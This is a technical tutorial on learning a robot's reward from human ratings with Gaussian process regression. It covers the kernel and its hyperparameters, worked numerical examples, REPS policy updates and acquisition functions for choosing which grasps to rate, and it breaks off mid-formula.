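# Learning a reward model from human ratings of robot behaviour with Gaussian process regression

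## Scoring a robot instead of programming its reward

Reward learning from ratings is a way to teach a robot a task without first writing a formula for success. A person watches the robot attempt the task and rates some of the attempts with a number. A regression method fits a function to those ratings, which then predicts a score for every attempt, including those nobody rated. The robot uses the predicted scores to improve by trial and error. *Active Reward Learning*, by Daniel, Viering and colleagues, used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and used that uncertainty to choose which attempts a person should rate.

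### Trial and error with a robot hand

Learning by trial and error is called reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) explain that the designer supplies a reward, a single number that measures how well the robot is doing, instead of spelling out the solution. For a robot that returns table-tennis balls, they suggest a reward based on successful hits, with energy consumption as a secondary criterion. The algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.

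In Daniel and colleagues' main experiment, a robot arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a cardboard box measuring 7.5 by 5.5 by 2 centimetres. The box held two metal bars weighing 350 grams together, so a grasp would fail if it was very unstable or merely squashed the cardboard. The hand had no camera and no information about the object except the forces at its fingertips, which the software calculated from the torques in the joints.

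A rollout is one execution of the task from start to finish. A trajectory is the record of what the robot and its surroundings did during the rollout, though many roboticists use the two words interchangeably. Rollouts on a real machine are expensive because someone usually has to supervise them and the hardware wears. Nobody can set up exactly the same starting conditions twice, either.

The robot varies a list of control parameters, written ω, between rollouts. For the hand, these are 15 numbers, one for each joint. The robot draws each new ω from its policy, typically a bell-shaped probability distribution around the best guess so far, and tries the grasp with those joint values. After a batch of rollouts, the algorithm shifts the distribution towards the draws that earned more reward. This method is called policy search, and in the box experiment it ran for ten batches of 15 rollouts.

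Other kinds of reinforcement learning first estimate how much future reward each possible situation offers. *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) explains that this suits robots badly because the estimate needs data from all over a huge space of situations and actions, and any error in it eventually affects the policy. Policy search explores only near the current policy, so, as Kober and colleagues note, it usually finds a local optimum and can miss a better solution far away.

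Drawing ω once per rollout has two further advantages. It avoids adding fresh random noise at every moment, which makes the motors jerk and can damage the robot. It also allows the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory, not just a sum of small rewards collected along the way. Deisenroth and colleagues give the example of a thrown ball, where the natural score is how close the ball came to its target. A person's rating of a whole grasp is likewise a single number given at the end.

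Often the robot should cope with a range of situations. The variables that stay fixed during a rollout but change between rollouts make up the context, s. Kupcsik, Deisenroth and colleagues (2015) use throwing as their illustration, with the target position as the context. For a grasping robot it could be the position of the box. In contextual policy search the policy becomes π(ω|s), a distribution over control parameters that depends on the context, and the algorithm tries to maximise

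J = ∫ μ(s) ∫ π(ω|s) R(s, ω) dω ds.

Here μ(s) describes how often each context occurs, and R(s, ω) is the expected reward for executing ω in context s. J is therefore the average reward over the contexts the robot encounters and the attempts it makes in them. The robot can sample contexts and attempts itself, but someone has to supply the reward.

### Where the reward comes from

The usual answer is that an engineer writes it. Kober and colleagues call this an often underestimated problem, and warn that the choice of reward can decide whether a task is learnable in reasonable time at all. Grasping looks like an easy case, since the box either comes up or it doesn't. Yet roboticists have proposed a variety of formulas for the stability of a grasp, and Daniel and colleagues point to evidence that grasps which people taught by guiding the robot's hand outperform the grasps those formulas favour.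 They also tried a formula of their own, which they call naive: it rewarded the hand for reaching a certain total force over all the fingers. The robot learned to pick up the box, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The formula had simply left out something the experimenters wanted, and they found that requirement hard to express in fingertip forces. (A naive formula is a soft target, of course. The comparison doesn't show what a patient engineer could have managed with the same forces.)

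A reward can also come from demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person shows the robot what to do, and an algorithm infers a reward that accounts for the demonstrated behaviour. The person may move the robot's arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or steer it remotely, but neither works well for fast, dynamic skills such as throwing a basketball. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, a longer journal version of the same work by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, notes that the demonstrator must be good both at the task and at performing it on a robot. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) points out that many robots have more actuators than a simple interface can control, and that only an expert can demonstrate some tasks, such as flying a simulated helicopter.

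This argument is much stronger for the basketball than for the box. People evidently can demonstrate good grasps, since the grasps that beat the stability formulas were guided by hand. For grasping, the appeal of ratings must be that scoring an attempt takes less effort than producing one.

The third source is ratings, where a person judges what the robot did. Someone who could never make a robot arm throw a basketball can still see whether the ball went in or how badly it missed. Daniel and colleagues write that even non-experts can indicate good grasps, but their experiments do not test this, because they rated the real robot themselves and left the performance of non-expert raters to future work. A person can also compare two attempts and name the better one instead of giving a number. This is easier to do consistently but leaves out how much better it was.

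### A score for each attempt, or a model of the scores

The simplest way to use a rating is to give it to the learning algorithm as the reward for that attempt. Knox and Stone describe two early systems that did roughly this. In a virtual kitchen, Thomaz and Breazeal's agent added the human's signal to the reward from the environment and maximised the total. Cobot, a program in the online community LambdaMOO, treated feedback from the people there as its reward. In the experiment with the box, this approach would need a rating for every rollout, or 150 in a single run. A careless score would also directly affect the policy update, with nothing to check it against.

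A system can instead learn what the person values from the ratings. A model fitted to a few rated grasps predicts scores for the rest, and policy search uses the predictions. This saves ratings only if the reward is easier to learn than the task, and Daniel and colleagues expect that it often is. That seems reasonable for grasping, because the robot has to coordinate fifteen joints, while a fairly simple pattern of forces may distinguish good grasps from bad ones. Fitting one model to all the ratings also lets errors in individual scores partly cancel.

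However, the robot is then maximising a predicted reward, and it can learn to exploit errors in the prediction. Deisenroth and colleagues report this in a related problem, where robots learn a model of their own physics and use it to practise. The learned models sometimes contain negative masses or negative friction, and policy search often exploits these impossibilities and ends up with a poor policy. The same can happen when a reward model wrongly predicts a high score for some unrated kind of grasp, so it is useful for the model to also indicate where its predictions are unreliable.

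TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a well-known early system that fits a model to a trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone tested it on two simulated tasks. The trainer watches the agent on a screen and can press one key to approve or another to disapprove at any time. The program uses a model to predict the feedback for each action in each situation, and after each key press it adjusts the model to reduce the prediction error. It leaves the model unchanged when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up predicted future feedback, on the reasoning that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it.

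One of the tasks was Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second and trainers could judge each placement of a piece. The other was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds in Mountain Car, too fast for trainers to respond to one action before the next, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

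In Tetris, nine trainers brought their agents to an average of about 66 cleared lines per game by the third game, when none of the other learning methods compared had passed five. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) had already reported more than 50 lines at the same stage. The trained agents learned faster, but the best policy search methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, after thousands of games. On Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better. This is some evidence that laypeople can judge an agent's behaviour, although pressing one of two keys is easier than choosing a number on a long scale.

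TAMER uses its predictions to choose the next action directly, whereas the box-grasping system uses the predicted score of a whole grasp as the reward for a separate policy search. The more important difference is who decides when to give feedback. In TAMER the trainer decides, and the agent can't choose what the trainer scores. It would also have little basis for choosing, because Knox and Stone's linear model predicts a single score with no measure of uncertainty. This hardly matters when feedback takes one key press. With the robot hand, a request for a rating (a query) takes the person's attention and the robot's time, because the robot repeats the grasp so that the person can watch it.

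### From joint settings to a number

Several steps lie between the settings of the hand's joints and the person's opinion of the grasp:

(s, ω) → τ → o = φ(τ) → R = f(o).

In context s, the robot executes control parameters ω, which produces a trajectory τ. The trajectory is partly random, so the same parameters can produce different movements. A fixed function φ then reduces the trajectory to an outcome o, a short list of features. For the box, these features are the magnitudes of the fingertip forces. Another function, f, maps the outcome to the latent reward, which is the person's underlying valuation and cannot be observed directly. The person's rating is a noisy measurement of this reward. Regression only has to learn f, because running the robot produces τ from ω and the engineer has fixed φ in advance.

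Using the outcome as the model's input keeps the regression small. A trajectory contains far too many numbers for a handful of ratings to cover, but a few forces are manageable. This simplification assumes, as Daniel and colleagues state openly, that the reward depends on the trajectory only through these features. Suppose two grasps produce identical fingertip forces, but the box hangs straight in one and tilted in the other. The model must predict the same reward for both, even though the rater, who watches the whole rollout, will score them differently. The model treats any part of the rater's judgement that isn't reflected in the forces as random error, so the robot can learn to keep the box straight only if tilting it changes the fingertip forces.

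The engineer must therefore still choose the features. Daniel and colleagues assume that good features are available, as designers of hand-written rewards also do. With ratings, the engineer no longer has to decide how to combine the forces into a score, but still has to decide to measure forces in the first place. Daniel and colleagues point out in the journal version that the regression can estimate from the data how much each feature matters, which helps somewhat when a feature is superfluous but not when one is missing.

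The same assumption makes the ratings reusable. A list of fingertip forces doesn't specify that the object is a cardboard box, so a model fitted to ratings of grasps on the box can also score grasps on another object. Those scores may be poor, since the new object may require forces that no rated grasp produced, or the rater may judge grasps on it by different standards.

Experiments can test how few ratings the robot needs to learn the task, whether a reward model fitted on one task still ranks attempts correctly on a similar one, and how errors in the ratings affect the fitted reward. People score inconsistently, and Knox and Stone suspected that trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves. If so, the same grasp would get a lower score late in training than at the start.

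## Fitting a Gaussian process to rated executions

Gaussian process regression predicts the reward of any outcome from a few ratings. It starts with a broad assumption about which reward functions are plausible and uses the ratings to narrow that assumption.

### Assumptions before the first rating

Write oᵢ for the outcome of the i-th rated rollout and rᵢ for its rating. Daniel and colleagues assume that

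rᵢ = f(oᵢ) + εᵢ, with εᵢ ~ N(0, β).

Here f(oᵢ) is the latent reward and εᵢ is the error in the rating. The errors follow N(0, β), a Gaussian distribution (bell curve) with mean zero and variance β, so about two thirds of the ratings fall within √β of the latent reward. In this model, the errors are also independent of each other and have the same variance for good and bad outcomes. This can't be exactly right on a scale that stops at 1000, because a rater can't overrate a grasp that deserves the maximum.

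The function f is unknown, so the model describes it with a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006, chapter *Regression*) define a Gaussian process as a set of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. In reward learning, each random variable is the latent reward of one possible outcome. The joint distribution gives each reward its own bell curve and each pair of rewards a covariance, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together.

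Two functions specify the whole process. The mean function gives the expected reward of each outcome before anyone has rated anything, and Daniel and colleagues set it to zero everywhere. The kernel gives the covariances. They use the squared exponential kernel,

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²),

where ‖o − o′‖ is the distance between two outcomes. For a single outcome the distance is zero and the kernel equals θ₀². This number, the signal variance, is the variance of each latent reward before the first rating. If θ₀ is 1, the model initially puts every reward at 0, give or take 1.

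The length scale θ₁ controls how quickly the correlation between two rewards falls as their outcomes get further apart. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. For a robot hand, a rating of one grasp is therefore strong evidence about grasps with nearly the same fingertip forces, but almost none about grasps with very different forces.

This kernel also makes f extremely smooth. Olsthoorn (2017) chose it for *Segmented active reward learning*, a master's thesis that extends the method, because he knew nothing about the reward in advance and wanted to exclude as few functions as possible. Smoothness is still a restriction for grasping. A box may hang securely at one level of force and drop at a slightly lower one, so the true reward may change abruptly. The model can only approximate an abrupt change with a steep slope, which requires a short length scale.

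### Updating on the ratings

Suppose the rater has scored n rollouts, and let r be the list of ratings. Under the assumptions above, the ratings also follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The covariance of two different ratings is the covariance of their latent rewards, k(oᵢ, oⱼ), because independent errors add nothing to it. The variance of a single rating is θ₀² + β, since its own error does count. Collecting these numbers in an n-by-n matrix gives

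K = [k(oᵢ, oⱼ)] + βI,

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Now take a new outcome o₊ that nobody has rated. Write f₊ for its latent reward and k₊ for the list of its kernel values with the n rated outcomes. Before anyone looks at the ratings, the joint distribution is

(r, f₊) ~ N(0, [K, k₊ ; k₊ᵀ, k(o₊, o₊)]),

with the semicolon separating the two rows of the covariance matrix. What remains is to find the distribution of f₊ once r is known, a step that statisticians call conditioning.

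Subtract the combination k₊ᵀK⁻¹r from f₊. The remainder has zero covariance with the ratings, because k₊ᵀ − k₊ᵀK⁻¹K = 0. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the ratings hold no further information about the remainder. The best prediction is therefore the part subtracted, and the remaining uncertainty is the variance of the remainder:

μ(o₊) = k₊ᵀ K⁻¹ r

σ²(o₊) = k(o₊, o₊) − k₊ᵀ K⁻¹ k₊.

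With a single rating, the first formula becomes k(o₊, o₁) r₁ / (θ₀² + β). The kernel value in the numerator scales the rating by how similar the two outcomes are, and the β in the denominator reduces it to account for noise. With more ratings, K⁻¹ also corrects for overlapping information, so two ratings of almost identical grasps don't count as two separate pieces of evidence about a third grasp.

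The second formula starts from the prior variance θ₀² and subtracts the uncertainty removed by rating outcomes. As Rasmussen and Williams point out, the result depends on where the rated outcomes lie but not on the ratings. If a rater gives the same grasp 900 and then −900, the uncertainty about that grasp falls by as much as if the scores had agreed. Contradictory scores can increase the uncertainty only indirectly, by causing the designer's software to fit a larger β.

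Daniel and colleagues use the variance only to choose queries and pass only the mean, μ, to policy search. A predicted reward of 500 therefore has the same effect on the policy update whether the prediction is confident or very uncertain.

### The reward and the next rating

σ² describes the uncertainty about the latent reward. If the robot asked the person to score o₊, the answer would contain a fresh error as well, so the variance of that new rating is σ²(o₊) + β. Even a model that knew the person's values perfectly couldn't predict the next rating to within less than this error.

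The two papers on active reward learning give different formulas for the predictive variance. The 2014 conference paper gives the variance of the latent reward. In the 2015 journal version, Daniel and colleagues use the same joint distribution but add β to the final variance, which makes it the variance of a new rating. Each formula is correct for the quantity it describes, and the predicted mean is the same in both papers.

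The difference matters for a rule, described in both papers, that requests a rating only if the ratio of uncertainty to noise, σ(o)/√β, exceeds a threshold. This ratio can fall towards zero as ratings accumulate if σ(o) is computed from the latent variance, but it can never fall below 1 if the variance includes β. The rule would then always request a rating for any threshold under 1, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose the variance and the threshold together.

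### Two ratings worked by hand

For example, suppose an outcome is a single number, such as a scaled grip force. The person rates outcome 1 at −0.5 and outcome 2 at 0.8. We set θ₀ = θ₁ = 1 and β = 0.1, so the typical error in a rating is √0.1, or about 0.32.

The two outcomes are one length scale apart, so their kernel value is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607. K has 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 in both diagonal positions and 0.607 in the other two. Its determinant is 1.1² − 0.607² ≈ 0.842, and multiplying its inverse by the ratings gives K⁻¹r ≈ (−1.229, 1.405). The predicted reward for any outcome o is then

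μ(o) = −1.229 k(o, 1) + 1.405 k(o, 2).

This is a sum of two bell curves, a negative one centred on the poor grasp and a positive one centred on the good grasp. For outcome 1.5, halfway between the two grasps, both kernel values are exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.882. The prediction is 0.882 × (−1.229 + 1.405) ≈ 0.16, and the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.30. The table lists this prediction with three others.

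| Outcome | Predicted reward | Standard deviation of the latent reward | Standard deviation of a new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The prediction for outcome 2 is 0.66, although the person rated that outcome 0.8. The formula gives a weight of 0.87 to this rating, 0.07 to the rating of −0.5 for the poor grasp nearby, and the remaining 0.06 to the prior mean of zero. The rating of 0.8 alone would have produced a prediction of 0.73. The poor grasp lowers it further because a high reward so close to a low one is somewhat implausible under this kernel. A larger β would move the prediction still further from the rating.

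At outcome 4, two length scales beyond the nearest rating, the prediction is 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.99. Before any ratings, the model had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the two ratings provide almost no information about this outcome. A rating mainly affects predictions for similar outcomes, and predictions far from any rating return to their starting values. A straight line fitted to the same two ratings would instead extend their trend indefinitely.

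The model still extends a trend a short way beyond the rated outcomes, as the row for outcome 2.5 shows. The predicted reward there is 0.84, higher than the prediction at either rated outcome and higher than the best rating. The reward rose from outcome 1 to outcome 2, and a smooth function that has been rising tends to keep rising for a while. Policy search will move in the right direction if the person prefers a firmer grip. But if the cardboard begins to crush at 2.5, the robot will pursue an error in the model, and the standard deviation of 0.51 will not prevent this because policy search uses only the mean. Asking the person to rate a grasp near 2.5 would show which is the case.

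In the example, the choice of variance also affects whether a grasp is queried. At outcome 2, the ratio of the standard deviation to √β is 0.93 for the latent reward and 1.37 for a new rating. With a threshold of 1, another such grasp would be queried only if the ratio used the standard deviation of a new rating.

### Choosing the length scale and the noise

The example simply assumed values for θ₀, θ₁ and β. These numbers are the hyperparameters of the model, and a designer rarely knows them in advance. Daniel and colleagues fit them to the ratings, an approach that goes back at least to Williams and Rasmussen (1995), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*. An optimiser looks for the values that make the observed ratings most probable after averaging over all the reward functions the model allows. This probability is the marginal likelihood, and its logarithm is

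log p(r) = −½ rᵀK⁻¹r − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures how well the ratings fit the pattern the kernel predicts. The second contains |K|, the determinant of K, which is large when the model allows for many different sets of ratings. The third is constant for a given number of ratings. Olsthoorn explains that without the second term, an optimiser could always improve the first by making K enormous, which amounts to assuming so much noise that any ratings would fit. The determinant penalises this because a model that allows for any ratings assigns little probability to the particular ones the person gave.

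Rasmussen and Williams show how the length scale affects the fit, using artificial data generated with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They fixed the length scale at two wrong values in turn and optimised the other hyperparameters. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, and the curve bent sharply to follow every small difference between neighbouring points. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the curve hardly moved. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true values. If the same thing happened with ratings, two different scores for similar grasps would be modelled as a real difference in quality under the short length scale, and as rater error under the long one.

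It is a much weaker guide when there are very few ratings. The next table applies the formula to the two ratings from the worked example, keeping θ₀ = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Length scale | Data fit | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.41 | −0.10 | −2.34 |
| 1 | −0.87 | 0.09 | −2.62 |
| 3 | −2.75 | 0.58 | −4.01 |

The last column includes the constant, −1.84, and all figures are rounded. A length scale of 3 does badly because it would make ratings as different as −0.5 and 0.8 unlikely for such similar outcomes. But the total is higher at 0.3 than at 1, and it keeps rising as the length scale approaches zero, where a rating gives no information about any outcome except the one rated. This makes sense, since two neighbouring outcomes with ratings of opposite sign provide no evidence that neighbours have similar rewards. The plausible predictions in the worked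 example therefore came from the assumed length scale as much as from the ratings.

Rasmussen's lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022) illustrate the usual case, in which a shorter length scale can fit the data almost exactly but does not have the highest marginal likelihood. This protection against overfitting depends on having enough neighbouring points to reveal a smooth pattern. The preference for 0.3 over 1 in the table is slight anyway, a factor of about 1.3 in probability, so a third rating could easily reverse it.

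The optimiser can also stop at a peak that isn't the highest, because Olsthoorn uses conjugate gradients, a method that repeatedly moves uphill from its current position. Williams (2006), in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, warns that the marginal likelihood can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data. A new rating may move the fit from one peak to another, which would abruptly change the predicted rewards of old rollouts even though the person's opinion of them had not changed.

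Williams describes two remedies that suit small data sets. One is to specify which hyperparameter values are plausible before seeing the data and combine this prior with the marginal likelihood, whereas Olsthoorn treats all values as equally probable. The other is to average predictions over many hyperparameter settings instead of choosing one. Williams also discusses cross-validation, which scores a setting by how well it predicts each data point from the others. He expects this to be more robust when the model's assumptions are wrong, as the assumption of equal Gaussian errors probably is for human raters. With six ratings, though, each prediction would be based on only five.

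The calculation is fast for as many grasps as a person would have the patience to score by hand. Software normally factorises K instead of inverting it directly, and according to Rasmussen and Williams the factorisation takes about n³/6 operations. For 30 ratings this is 4,500 operations, which the optimiser can repeat hundreds of times without a noticeable delay. Computation time does matter for large data sets. With 44,484 measurements from a robot arm, Rasmussen and Williams resorted to an approximation based on a subset of 4,096.

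### A separate length scale for each feature

The kernel above uses one length scale for all the features of an outcome. A change of one unit in the thumb's force then counts exactly as much as a change of one unit in the little finger's force, even if the rater cares only about the thumb. The usual extension gives each feature j its own length scale, ℓⱼ:

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−½ Σⱼ (oⱼ − o′ⱼ)² / ℓⱼ²).

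If ℓⱼ is very long, feature j has almost no effect on the correlation between two grasps. Two grasps that differ only by one unit in a feature with a length scale of 10 still have a correlation of 0.995. The optimiser fits the length scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, and a feature that doesn't help to explain the ratings tends to get a long one. This is called automatic relevance determination, and Daniel and colleagues rely on it in the journal version to weigh the features.

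This kind of kernel can reduce the number of ratings needed. Once the fitted model treats the little finger's force as irrelevant, a score for one grasp also applies to grasps that differ only in that force, so the rater doesn't need to see examples of each. Rasmussen and Williams used this kind of kernel to predict the torque in one joint of a robot arm from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. Their model's error was 0.011 of the variance in the test data, compared with 0.075 for linear regression.

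That experiment had thousands of measurements to set 21 length scales. Here the optimiser has to choose seven numbers, one length scale for each of five fingertip forces plus θ₀ and β. In one of the trials with the cardboard box, the robot asked for only six ratings. Six ratings can't reliably determine seven numbers, so the length scales fitted to them are weak evidence of which fingers the rater cared about. The predictions may still be good enough to rank grasps, which is less demanding.

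Even with plenty of data, a length scale is an imperfect measure of importance. It is expressed in the units of its feature, so a length scale in newtons can't be meaningfully compared with one in degrees unless the features are rescaled. It also reflects how sharply the reward curves as a feature changes, so a feature with a large but linear effect can have a long length scale. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, describe the inverse length scale as a proxy for relevance and propose examining how sensitive the model's predictions are to each feature instead. Neither approach helps if a feature hardly varied among the rated rollouts. If every grasp the person scored used the same thumb force, the ratings can't show whether thumb force matters.

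### The meaning of zero

In the grasping experiment, the person gave ratings between −1000 and 1000. Multiplying the ratings in the worked example by 1000 gives −500 and 800. With θ₀ = 1000 and a noise standard deviation of 316, every prediction also grows by a factor of 1000, so outcome 2 has a predicted reward of 660. An outcome far from all the rated outcomes has a predicted reward of 0, with a standard deviation of 1000.

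Olsthoorn justifies the zero mean by saying he had no prior knowledge of how the features relate to the reward. Policy search nevertheless treats zero, the middle of the rating scale, as a real prediction. Early in training, when most grasps fail and score around −800, an unfamiliar grasp is predicted to score about 800 points higher, which encourages the robot to experiment. Once the robot has found grasps worth 800, an unfamiliar one is predicted to score 800 points lower, so the search tends to stay near grasps already tried. This behaviour is fairly sensible, but it depends on the rater using both halves of the scale.

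If a rater scored failures at 0 and successes at up to 1000, the ranking of grasps would be the same, but the model would predict failure for every unfamiliar grasp. One remedy is to subtract the average rating before fitting and add it back afterwards. Rasmussen and Williams centred their robot-arm data in this way. The model then predicts the average score so far for an unfamiliar grasp, and this average will rise during training if the robot improves and keeps requesting ratings for its better attempts.

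## A simulated five-joint arm that learns its reward and its movement together

A Gaussian process predicts reliably only near outcomes that a person has rated, and an untrained robot produces hardly any good outcomes to rate. A reward model fitted to a robot hand's first attempts could rank bad grasps against each other, but it would have little basis for scoring a good one. The robot can't find good grasps first, because it needs a reward to search for them. Daniel and colleagues therefore alternate between training the reward model and training the policy. As the policy improves, it produces better outcomes to rate, and the new ratings guide further training.

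The researchers first tested the method on a simulated arm with five joints. The task has a known formula for the true reward, so they could measure how well the arm performed and use a noisy version of the formula in place of a human rater.

### One round of learning

The initial policy is a single bell-shaped distribution with a random centre, and the reward model contains no ratings yet. Each round of learning then has six steps:

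1. The robot draws a batch of control parameters from its policy, executes them and records the outcome of each rollout.
2. The reward model predicts a reward for each outcome.
3. Policy search shifts the policy towards the attempts with higher predicted rewards.
4. An acquisition function, a formula for how useful a rating would be, gives each candidate outcome a value. The software nominates the outcome with the highest value.
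5. If nobody has rated that outcome and its prediction is uncertain enough, the robot repeats the rollout and the person rates it. The software adds the rating to the model and returns to step 4. Otherwise, it asks for no more ratings in this round.
6. The software refits the model's length scale, signal variance and noise variance to all the ratings.

The published algorithm table uses this order, but in the text Daniel and colleagues put the queries before the policy update, which makes better use of the ratings. In the table's order, the first update relies on an empty model that predicts zero for every attempt, so the update can't favour any of them, and each later rating takes effect one batch late.

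The person watches a repeat of the rollout, but the software pairs each new rating with the outcome of the original. The two can be identical in a simulation, but on a real robot the repeat may differ slightly, which adds to the error in the rating.

### Limiting each change of policy

In step 3, the robot could simply adopt the best attempt so far. Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, warn that an update of this kind removes most of the exploration and often settles early on a poor solution. Their method, known as REPS, instead looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay close to the policy that generated the data. For a single context, it solves

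maximise ∫ π(ω) R(ω) dω, subject to ∫ π(ω) log(π(ω)/q(ω)) dω ≤ ε.

Here q is the old policy and π is the new one. The integral in the constraint is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between them. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to attempts that were rare under the old one. The designer chooses the limit ε. Peters and colleagues note that a larger value allows bigger steps, but that one that is too large can destroy the policy.

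The solution has a simple form:

π(ω) ∝ q(ω) exp(R(ω)/η).

Each attempt gains or loses probability according to its reward, and η controls how sharply. The software finds η by minimising

g(η) = ηε + η log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(Rᵢ/η)],

where R₁ to R_N are the predicted rewards of the N rollouts in the batch. It then gives each rollout a weight proportional to exp(Rᵢ/η) and fits a new Gaussian distribution to the weighted control parameters. If the context varies, the software first subtracts a baseline from each reward, roughly what the robot can expect in that context, so that an attempt gets no credit for an easy starting position.

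Suppose a batch contains four rollouts with predicted rewards of 900, 700, 500 and 300. The table shows their weights under a strict and a loose limit. With no update, each would have a weight of 0.25.

| Predicted reward | Weight with ε = 0.025 | Weight with ε = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 700 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 300 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The new policy is still close to the average of all four attempts under the strict limit, but the best attempt dominates under the loose one, so any error in that attempt's predicted reward affects the new policy much more.

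Daniel and colleagues chose REPS because it changes the policy in small steps, which suits a reward model that is only valid near its data. If the policy changes gradually, most new outcomes will resemble ones the person has already rated, so the old ratings remain useful. But this depends on the task, because REPS limits the change in the control parameters, not in the outcomes. A slightly different joint angle could make a finger miss the box and produce forces unlike any the person has rated.

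The weights depend only on how the predicted rewards in a batch compare with each other. Adding 100 to all four rewards in the example, or doubling them, would leave the weights unchanged for the same ε. The model's accuracy therefore matters more as learning progresses. An error of 20 points hardly matters when attempts differ by hundreds, but it can reverse the order of two attempts once all scores in the batch fall between 950 and 980. Daniel and colleagues say that the model needs a rough picture of the reward early on and more closely spaced ratings once the policy begins to converge.

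Small steps also make the result depend on the starting point. When Peters and colleagues used REPS to choose between strokes in simulated table tennis, learning that started from a policy hitting about 24% of balls quickly stopped improving at about 39%. Starting from a better policy, it reached up to 59%.

### Choosing an outcome to rate

The acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of an unknown function from only a few evaluations. These methods can normally evaluate the function at any point. But here the reward model takes outcomes as its input, and the robot does not know which movements would produce a particular outcome. It can't produce a given set of fingertip forces on demand, and some sets might be physically impossible. In the journal version, Daniel and colleagues add that learning to predict outcomes from control parameters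 would usually take far more rollouts.

The robot can therefore ask for ratings only of outcomes it has already produced, since it can repeat the control parameters that led to them. For the five-joint arm, Daniel and colleagues further restricted new queries to outcomes from the latest batch. Older outcomes may lie in regions where the current policy no longer produces outcomes, and a better reward model there would not improve the policy.

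They tried three standard acquisition functions. Write o* for the best outcome rated so far, and let

M = (μ(o) − f(o*) − ξ) / σ(o).

This is the predicted improvement over the best rated outcome, less a small margin ξ, in units of the prediction's standard deviation. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ρ for its density, the functions are

probability of improvement: PI(o) = Φ(M)

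expected improvement: EI(o) = (μ(o) − f(o*) − ξ) Φ(M) + σ(o) ρ(M)

upper confidence bound: UCB(o) = μ(o) + √γₙ σ(o), with γₙ = 2 log(n^(d/2+2) π² / 3δ).

Probability of improvement measures how likely an outcome is to beat the best one by any amount. Expected improvement also accounts for the size of the improvement, so an uncertain outcome that might be excellent can score higher than one that is probably slightly better. The upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of the reward, with a weight on uncertainty that depends on the number of ratings n, the number of features d and a small probability δ that the designer chooses. A fourth method, GP-Hedge, takes the highest-scoring outcome under each of these functions and picks one at random, favouring functions whose earlier candidates had high predicted rewards.

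The two rated grasps from the worked example show how the functions differ. The person rated outcome 1 at −0.5 and outcome 2 at 0.8. The table uses the standard deviation of the latent reward, sets ξ = 0 and δ = 0.1, and takes the model's prediction of 0.66 as f(o*).

| Outcome | Predicted reward | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
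| 2 (already rated) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 3.37 |

Probability of improvement and expected improvement both nominate outcome 2.5. The upper confidence bound nominates outcome 4, far from both ratings.

The formulas contain f(o*), the latent reward of the best outcome, which nobody can observe. Using the highest human rating in its place would set the target too high whenever an error had inflated that rating. Using the model's prediction, as in the table, reduces this problem. The margin ξ has to fit the rating scale. Daniel and colleagues mention a suggested value of 0.01 for expected improvement, which would make practically no difference on a scale that runs to 1000.

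### Deciding when to stop asking

An acquisition function always has a highest value, so finding it doesn't show whether another rating is worth the person's time. Daniel and colleagues added a stopping rule called sparse sampling. Outcomes that the person has already rated stay among the candidates, and if one of them gets the highest value, the robot asks for no more ratings in that round. A conventional algorithm would instead request a rating for the best unrated outcome.

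Under this rule, probability of improvement leads the robot to ask for very few ratings. If ξ is zero and f(o*) is the model's own prediction, the best rated outcome always has a value of 0.5. An unrated outcome can exceed this only if its predicted reward is higher, so the robot never asks about an outcome that looks worse, however uncertain the prediction. If the robot had not produced outcome 2.5 in the example, it would have chosen the rated outcome 2 and stopped, whereas with expected improvement it would have gone on to outcome 4.

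The nominated outcome also has to satisfy

σ(o)/√β > λ,

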